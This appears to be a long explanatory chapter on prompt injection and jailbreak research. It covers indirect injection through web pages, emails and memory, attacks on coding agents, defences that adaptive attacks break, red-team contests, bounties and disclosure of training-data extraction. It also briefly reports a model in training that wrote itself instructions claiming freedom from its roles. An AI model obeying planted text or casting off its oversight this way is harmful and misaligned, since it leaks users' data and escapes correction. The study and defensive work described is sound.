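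Preamble released its report on 22 September. The next day, Cefalu explained in a comment on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022) that the issue was already in the news and that people had used the attack in the wild. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first publication. The evidence for the May date is Preamble's own record of its emails, and there is no sign that Goodside knew about those emails.

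Keeping quiet seems to have achieved little. GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix, as Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* acknowledges, so the weakness was still there when other people found it. Preamble only later claimed to have found it first. Developers building applications on GPT-3 could at least have limited what those applications could do, but a private report to OpenAI didn't reach them. Goodside's posts gave them an example to try, and Willison gave them a name to search for.

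### Attacking someone else's assistant

In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed the malicious text directly into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead leave the text where another person's assistant would find it. They called this indirect prompt injection. The team, from Saarland University, the CISPA research centre and the company sequire technology, treated it as a computer security problem. They argued that if a model follows instructions in whatever it retrieves, reading an untrusted page is like running untrusted code.

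Researchers tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Hidden text on a page made the chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The researchers also built applications on GPT-4. In one, an incoming email made the assistant read the user's address book and forward the message to the contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, planted text made the assistant talk like a pirate and save the text in its long-term notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation. It then read the notes and started talking like a pirate again.

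Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but didn't measure how often they succeeded. They used local files and mock applications to avoid harming anyone. Their attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well inside larger programs. But many of the injections worked on the first attempt, and the team left in the spelling mistakes to show how little skill it took to write them.

Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about their findings before publishing, although they considered it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a model. They also published the attack texts. They wanted users to know the risk, and they saw little point in waiting for a clear-cut defence because a decade of research on adversarial examples suggested that one would be hard to find.

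The work reached both communities in the same year. The slides for the Black Hat talk, *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), begin with model misalignment and then turn to injection, so the security professionals in the audience heard about an alignment problem first. The paper also appeared at the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, an academic meeting. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a paper on securing language models, cites the workshop version.

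### Rehberger's month of bugs

Practitioners then tested the products one by one. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has spent years attacking AI agents and reporting the results to their makers. In his slides for the HackSpaceCon conference, he recommends the paper by Greshake and colleagues and warns that prompt injection has no deterministic solution and "there might never be one".

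In August 2025 Rehberger published almost daily. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, most of them about coding agents, which read and write software for their users. The posts covered OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Devin and Windsurf, which was the subject of four posts. In most cases, planted text could make the product leak private data or run an attacker's commands. Rehberger personally spent $500 testing Devin. The last post demonstrated a virus that used AI agents to spread.

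Two of the findings, in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, have CVE numbers. The entries cover what an injection could do in each product, which was to send data out of Claude Code or run code through Copilot. A vendor can fix that even if nobody can stop the underlying model from following planted text. One post described an ordinary software bug rather than an injection, a faulty check on file locations in an Anthropic tool.

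Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) explains that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, and that Rehberger also wanted to expose vendors who didn't respond. The L0pht had pressured software companies in much the same way. Halfway through the month, Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) called the series "fantastic and horrifying" because it showed how widespread the problem still was almost three years after it was named.

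### Why 99% isn't enough

Developers began proposing fixes as soon as Goodside's examples appeared. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed format, and another developer found a way around it. Others suggested using a second model to detect injections, and someone soon wrote an injection that also told the detector to report nothing. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but not this one.

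Willison's next post argued that "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *Let Technology Solve the Problem*, 2022), and security practitioners have made this argument ever since. Ordinary failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the 1% of cases where the solution fails.

Even an attacker who just keeps trying will probably find it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

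1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a prompt injection succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%. With indirect injection, the attacker can spread those attempts across many victims. If someone sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose assistants resist 99% of the time, about 100 assistants will follow the injected instructions.

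Willison (2025) disputes the claim that no security measure is perfect, which people often use to argue that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is still worth having. Parameterised queries, used correctly, stop SQL injection completely. If a programmer forgets to use one, someone can report the mistake, and fixing it restores complete protection. There is no equivalent fix for the 1% of attacks that still succeed against a model.

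The argument is strongest when attempts take little effort and one success does lasting damage, as when an assistant sends a stranger the user's private files. It is weaker when a company can spot repeated attempts and block the sender, as Facebook's spam defences do, and a filter can then be worth having. Practitioners call such a filter a mitigation, and object when a company relies on it as a boundary, meaning something an attacker can't cross.

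### Testing twelve defences

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, often reporting that almost no attacks got through. Most had tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences against adaptive attacks. The 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, as well as organisers of HackAPrompt, which runs public attack contests.

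Nasr and colleagues automated their attacks with a simple loop that proposes some attacks, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to write new ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most successful attempts. In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model is trained on its scores. A third version computes gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but the researchers found that unreliable for text and generally recommend the others. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

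| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Has a second model detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks for interference using a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
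| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. The two defences in the first row had kept the success rate as low as 1% against a fixed list of attacks. The search attack got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step needed to complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

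MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action again, the planted text probably caused it. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that applied only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, and the same reasoning applies here.

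On the subset of tests where Nasr and colleagues compared them, human contestants succeeded in every case and the automated search attack in 69%. The contestants' result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical contestant would beat the program.

The tests also favoured the attackers, who had large amounts of computing power and in some tests could see how confident the detector was, which a stranger sending an email could not. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The rates come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the 12.

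Carlini had warned alignment researchers that language model defences would be harder to check than defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues, researchers at three leading AI companies, go further. They argue that checking these defences is less like research on adversarial examples than like computer security, where experts design attacks by hand for each target. They also consider language model defences to be tested worse than image defences were ten years earlier, which agrees with what practitioners had been telling them since 2022.

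### Training the model or restricting the system

An AI company can train its models to ignore planted instructions, or it can design the surrounding software so that obeying them does little harm. Training leaves the product's features intact and can greatly reduce the attacks' success rate, but nobody can say which attacks will still work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates in 2022.

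*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) argues from the history of cybersecurity that models should be designed for security from the beginning, rather than given defences one at a time, because attackers sidestep each new defence.

The best-known design for agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever the plan needs, but it can't take actions. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against fixed rules before taking it.

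For example, a user might ask to send a colleague the bakery's opening hours. The plan is to find the newsletter, extract the hours, look up the colleague's address and send the message. A planted line in the newsletter could still make the second model report the wrong hours. It couldn't add a step to the plan or change the recipient, because the first model never reads the newsletter. If an address did come from the newsletter, a rule could hold the message until the user approved it.

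CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison described in a blog post in April 2023, so here a lab developed a practitioner's idea into a working defence. Willison, who had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, called CaMeL a promising new direction. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

This kind of protection works only if someone writes the rules and the assistant can plan before it reads anything. A user who says "do whatever my manager's email asks" wants the assistant to follow the email's instructions, so no design can treat the email as only data.

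Willison has a simpler test, the "lethal trifecta", under which an agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, and the last is usually the easiest to restrict. In 2025 Meta published a similar rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which drew on Willison's idea. Willison (2025) discussed the rule alongside *The Attacker Moves Second* in *New prompt injection papers*.

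Fixed rules can also have flaws. Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search or a page it had already opened. This rule was meant to stop it from sending out private information in a made-up address. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that an attacker could use a malicious site to offer Claude a chain of links, one for each letter, and learn the user's name from the links it followed. Anthropic fixed this by stopping Claude from following links found on the pages it opened. It paid no bounty, saying that it had already found the problem. Willison had described this kind of repair, in which someone finds a mistake in a rule and an engineer corrects it.

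### What the 2026 figures show

AI companies publish much more detailed results than they did in 2022. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarised, gives separate rates for different settings and numbers of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. The last row of the table is from a test Anthropic commissioned.

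| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct injection by the user | About 0.05% |
| | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 in auto mode (August) | 72 indirect scenarios, ten runs each | 0% |

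The setting a model works in clearly matters as much as which model it is. The figures for Opus 4.6 also show how misleading it can be to assume that attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached about 79% after eight attempts, not 200. Evidently, some scenarios fall quickly and others resist nearly every attempt. Persistence still helped the attacker a lot, but less than independence would predict.

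The newest models seem considerably harder to inject. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. In a public challenge in June, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, and none extracted its secret. Willison, who had warned about the problem for years, accepted that the labs' training was working but still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

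Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for most of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second model checks each action the coding agent proposes, so the user doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic had good evidence that people do this checking poorly. When 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89%. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

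If those attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario probably tend to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would rise to about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios didn't include.

Rehberger published a prompt injection attack on Claude Code on 26 August. The user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the site leads the agent to download files, including a suspicious program. The agent refuses to run the program and writes its own replacement, but running the replacement also loads another file that Rehberger planted. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three of five runs of its main version, and in three of five and four of five runs of two other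 versions. Rehberger warned that these were small samples. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed an instruction on the website. Each step was a reasonable response to misleading surroundings. The result therefore contradicts Anthropic's 0% rate less, but it also shows that users can infer little about the next attack from a low rate on known scenarios.

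Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. According to his paraphrase in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the reply also described auto mode as a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee". Rehberger argues that the real boundary is a sandbox with limited network access, and Crosley attributes the same view to Anthropic. Earlier that month, an Anthropic employee had been more confident, writing that the company should have called its post about auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta".

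Reports from outside the labs are less encouraging than the test results. Early in 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, whose developers had been slow to act on a report that someone could take over their release process through a prompt injection. It only installed another AI assistant, but it could have done much worse. In July, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, a self-spreading attack of the kind Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated in 2023. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but no fix for the whole class of attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing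 tools for indirect injection.

### What the labs adopted

The labs have adopted more of the practitioners' advice on testing than of their advice on design. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting results after 200 attempts as well as after one, in line with the argument about 99%. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to keep finding new injections instead of relying on a fixed list. Neither company is known to have credited practitioners for these changes, and staff at both had helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the changes may owe as much to academic research on adversarial examples as to hackers.

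OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. It uses fixed rules, which planted text cannot override, to limit network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the feature but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is meant for people at elevated risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

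Labs have most resisted advice to isolate agents by default. Practitioners have wanted a deterministic sandbox around every coding agent, and Willison objected in March 2026 that auto mode relies on one AI model to check another. Anthropic made auto mode the default anyway. Its figures on human approval are a fair defence if the alternative is approval by a tired user, but they don't compare auto mode with a sandbox.

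Safety researchers have also begun to find injections that models write themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model in training, while summarising its own work so that it could continue, had added instructions telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, found such cases extremely rare, and noted that they came from a different training run from the one that produced GPT-6 Astra. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, which is similar to Willison's view of injection filters.

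## Jailbreak contests and bug bounties for AI safeguards

The attack success rates that AI companies publish depend on who supplied the attacks. Some of the best chatbot attackers began as hobbyists who traded screenshots of misbehaving models online. Contests and bounties now pay for this skill, and AI companies receive much of the resulting data.

### Attacking chatbots for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each of them to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Interviewees who were willing attacked a model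 on a shared screen while explaining their thinking.

The study used grounded theory, which means the researchers labeled passages of the interviews and built an explanation from the labels instead of testing a hypothesis. They stopped after 28 interviews because the later ones added little. One interviewee helped with the analysis, which brought in expertise but made the study less independent of its subjects.

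Six people called the activity "prompt engineering", four called it "red teaming", and others suggested "alchemy" and "scrying". Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming", although most of these people lacked the client and agreed target that a security red team would have.

Most of them attacked the models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some were worried about the technology and wanted to show that its makers didn't have it under control. One wanted people to see that a clever opponent could make the models "break down immediately". Another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

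Professionals were already learning from them. A member of one company's red team said the team started with an academic framework for attacking machine learning systems. The framework didn't suit models that output text instead of a number, so the team started again and did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months.

Most of the hobbyists had no organised way to track their prompts or the models' answers, and many thought they should have one. One described their "notes and notes and notes" as a jumbled mess. The community's knowledge was mostly in screenshots scattered around the internet, which a few enthusiasts collected and annotated. A screenshot of a successful jailbreak doesn't show how many attempts came before it or whether it would work again. It also preserves the prompt's exact wording, which went out of date faster than the general strategy behind it.

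The study can't show how common any of this was. Its sample came from people who shared their attacks openly, so it would have missed anyone who kept them secret or sold them. Only four of the 12 women and other non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to an interview.

### Turning a hobby into data

A contest can collect thousands of attacks in one format, along with a record of whether each one worked. HackAPrompt, an early example, drew over 2,800 participants and more than 600,000 prompts in 2023. Earlier work on prompt injection was limited to small case studies and qualitative analysis, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), whose co-authors included a competition winner.

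HackAPrompt contestants nearly always had to make the model print a fixed phrase, with different obstacles at each of ten levels. A program can check for a phrase instantly, but few real attackers want a chatbot to print one. Inie and colleagues wondered whether this goal had influenced the strategies people used. Two of the contest's organisers later helped Nasr and colleagues test published defences.

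Microsoft ran a smaller prompt injection contest, LLMail-Inject, over the winter of 2024–25. It offered $10,000 to the top four teams and invited the winners to help present the results at the SaTML conference (*Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject*, 2024). Microsoft said one purpose was to educate people about indirect injection (*Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Tsun-Han Chiang, who won third prize and trains language models for a living, said the contest "helps me re-think the importance of LLM safety".

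The largest series belongs to Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sells safeguards of its own. Its contests run on a website called the Arena. The table shows three of them:

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot jailbreaks, 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | Not stated (10,000 submitted) | $40,000 |
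| AI agents, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Indirect injection, published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

### Rules, judges and prizes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AISI sponsored the 2025 contest, which ran for a month. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and AISI, describes 44 scenarios and 22 models whose names were hidden from contestants. In one scenario, an agent sells insulin under a law that caps the price at $35 a vial. The contestant has to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each.

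An automated judge ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts from AISI and its American counterpart. Under the other rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, contestants had to write every attack by hand, couldn't try to identify the models, and had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest.

The contest awarded $86,000 to those who broke the most combinations of model and scenario, and $25,800 to the first people to break a model in every scenario of a given week. It split another $45,000 among all successful attacks, up to a limit. New contestants could win $100 for their first success. The remaining $10,000 in prize money went to people who found models refusing harmless requests, which helps show whether a model is safe only because it refuses too much.

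Under the Arena's terms as of June 2025, contestants grant Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share each entry "for any purpose". Gray Swan told contestants in 2025 that it didn't train its own defences on their attacks, but the licence appears to allow it.

Gray Swan and AISI built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from those that succeeded in the contest. When they ran it on 19 models, most failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. This is less surprising because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model, but two models that hadn't been in the contest also failed. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break.

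### What a success rate counts

In the later contest, contestants had to plant text that made an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that all 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates count every attempt, including ones a contestant tried and abandoned. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But contestants sent only 67,634 of those attempts to the judges, and 12.8% of these succeeded. A company could truthfully quote either number, so a rate means little without an explanation of what counted as an attempt.

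Contestants also knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A few skilled people also influenced the results disproportionately.

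Two government institutes and several labs took part in the research, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. AISI and the American institute, CAISI, received all of the attacks. The public received the testing software and 95 of the attacks, about 1% of those that succeeded. These 95 worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models.

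Withholding the rest makes sense because some of the strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. Publishing them could help attackers target products whose makers have no complete fix. But outside researchers can't examine most of the evidence behind the published rates. They can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark on a model, but they won't learn much about why it failed.

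Andy Zou of Gray Swan presented the results to safety researchers at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and argued in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for example, that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

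### Bounties for a single safeguard

Companies also offer bounties to test whether anyone can break a particular safeguard. The best-documented example is Anthropic's bounty for its constitutional classifiers, filters that check users' messages to a model and the model's replies. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained the filters on them.

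Anthropic offered hackers up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, this early version of the safeguard refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight levels to pass. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

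The two results don't contradict each other, because the filters and the tasks had changed. They do show that a clean record is weak evidence of how the next version of a system will hold up, or how the system will fare against the next few hundred attackers. The hours attackers spent still help a company estimate how much effort an attack takes, which it couldn't learn from a pass or fail result. In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a new round.

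In 2025, OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person to use one universal jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000. Participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. It is unclear whether anyone won.

Conventional security flaws can earn researchers far more than jailbreaks. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is almost seven times what it had offered for a universal jailbreak a year earlier. OpenAI also planned a security sprint with outside researchers.

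### What the money buys

Contests are cheap for the labs. In 2025 the prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack, though running the contest cost more than the prizes. The attackers were also more varied than a company's own staff, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Most contestants are poorly paid. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. Bettridge had never fully supported AI and started because "seeing the model fail was a funny thing to me sometimes", but later came to see the testing as important. In one set of totals on Gray Swan's tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers had broken a model.

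By June 2025 Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among contestants. The top ten in that year's contest could also get fast-tracked job interviews at AISI, which gave skilled jailbreakers a way into government safety research.

Some contestants take part for the community. Ayla Croft, who finished 31st in the 2024 contest, had practised at DEF CON that summer. Croft's *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* describes the community as the best part, with members sharing tips on Discord while competing for the same prizes. Croft also learned a lot from how differently the models responded, but couldn't tell which company had made which model.

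### What goes unrecorded

Contests have partly solved the hobbyists' record-keeping problem. The Arena records failed attempts as well as successful ones, so researchers with access can see what didn't work, but it doesn't record why people tried it.

Suppose a contestant attacks the insulin seller 12 times and succeeds on the last attempt. After each failure, the contestant forms a theory about what the agent is checking and changes the attack accordingly. The record contains the 12 prompts but not the theories. A developer can train the model to resist the twelfth prompt but has to guess which of the other 11 nearly worked. Inie and colleagues captured some of this reasoning by having people think aloud, which is practical with 28 people but much harder with 2,000.

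The prizes also influence what people look for. In 2025, contestants earned no extra points for a second success in the same scenario against the same model, but they could score again with the same trick in a different scenario or against a different model. This rewarded finding one widely useful attack and repeating it. Such an attack is worth knowing about, but the repetition can make a collection look more varied than it is, the problem Zorz describes in training data. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a copy with one changed word would still have counted.

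At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan ran a small contest with four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel of judges. It told contestants, "The more interesting your attack, the better." The 2024 DEF CON exercise paid most for evidence of systematic failure. Both approaches need people to read the entries, which would be slow and expensive with tens of thousands of successful attacks. It might be cheaper to pay the best contestants to explain briefly how they worked, including what they tried and abandoned.

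Nondisclosure agreements are a bigger obstacle. Contestants in the 2025 public contest could discuss their attacks after 30 days, which is shorter than the usual 90-day deadline in security. Participants in OpenAI's biological bounty could publish neither their successes nor their failures. Secrecy is easy to justify for a method that could help someone make a weapon, but harder to justify for a general account of which defences held up and how long people spent attacking them. Anthropic published some of that information without revealing a working attack.

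### A harder game for amateurs

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with an indirect prompt injection contest offering $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the labs, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models without safeguards.

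Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's Discord community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience.

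Results from a November 2026 contest support the view that the best models are hard to break. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest of the 24 models.

OpenAI is also automating more of the work. *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained its automated attacker because existing approaches to red teaming don't scale. Such a model can make far more attempts than a person, and its developers can keep a complete record of them. But in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human contestants found attacks that the automated search had missed.

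## Reporting a flaw in an AI model

Gray Swan's contestants knew where to submit an attack and how long to keep it confidential. Someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot without being asked to look for one has to work this out alone, usually from rules that security researchers wrote for ordinary software. Those rules make several assumptions that often don't hold for AI models.

### What coordinated disclosure assumes

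Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed photo crashes a messaging app and lets the sender run code on the recipient's phone. The researcher sends the photo to the app's maker, where an engineer reproduces the crash and corrects the faulty line of code. The company releases an update, most users install it, and the researcher publishes the finding on the agreed date.

This works because one company is responsible for the app and knows how to correct the code. The photo also causes the crash every time, so the engineer can confirm the report in minutes. A deadline puts useful pressure on the company because protecting users depends only on its willingness to do the work.

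Suppose a chatbot sometimes reveals private text from its training data. The company that runs it is easy to find, but rivals may have trained their models in the same way and have the same problem. The leak may appear in only one conversation out of 200. If an engineer repeats the researcher's prompt 20 times, the chance of seeing nothing unusual is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, and the engineer may close the report as a mistake. It would take about 600 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak. Checking a repair takes just as long, because the engineer needs about 600 clean conversations to be equally confident that the rate is now below one in 200. If nobody knows how to repair the model, a disclosure deadline only determines when attackers learn about the flaw.

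Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that most people use models through a company's servers and can't see which version is running. Once the company changes the model, nobody outside can reproduce the flaw, so a researcher whose report was ignored can't easily show that it was right.

It isn't always clear whether a chatbot has leaked a real patient's data or invented a convincing patient. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, calls this the "Hallucination–Breach Ambiguity Problem" and describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. An outsider would have struggled to tell whether the information was real, because only OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's answers with its users' records. Uzonyi says that OpenAI's first review of the reports failed and that the company later reopened and validated them. Bugcrowd,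 which runs OpenAI's bounty programme, lists the flaw as fixed, with a $2,000 reward.

### Ninety days for ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for a different paper when he noticed that ChatGPT, asked to repeat one word over and over, eventually switched to unrelated text. On 31 July Nasr's team found that long passages of this text also appeared in The Pile, a public dataset that developers use to train language models. ChatGPT was reproducing its training data, and one output included a real email address and phone number.

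In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues built a searchable index of about nine terabytes of web text to check whether a model was repeating its training data or making text up. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In news articles written after the datasets were compiled, they had found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 examples of training data from ChatGPT.

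In standard tests, ChatGPT had appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. This was probably because OpenAI had trained it to act as a helpful assistant, and an assistant doesn't normally recite web pages. The training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's account for general readers, therefore recommends testing both the finished product and the base model, which hasn't had alignment training. The privacy flaw reported to OpenAI also gave safety researchers evidence that a model can pass the best available tests and still have the problem those tests were designed to find.

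The team sent OpenAI a draft of its paper on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. It also sent drafts to the makers of the open models it had studied. In early August, several other people had independently discovered the strange behaviour, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, without realising that the text came from the training data. The flaw was therefore already partly public, and the 90-day wait did more to keep the explanation secret than the attack.

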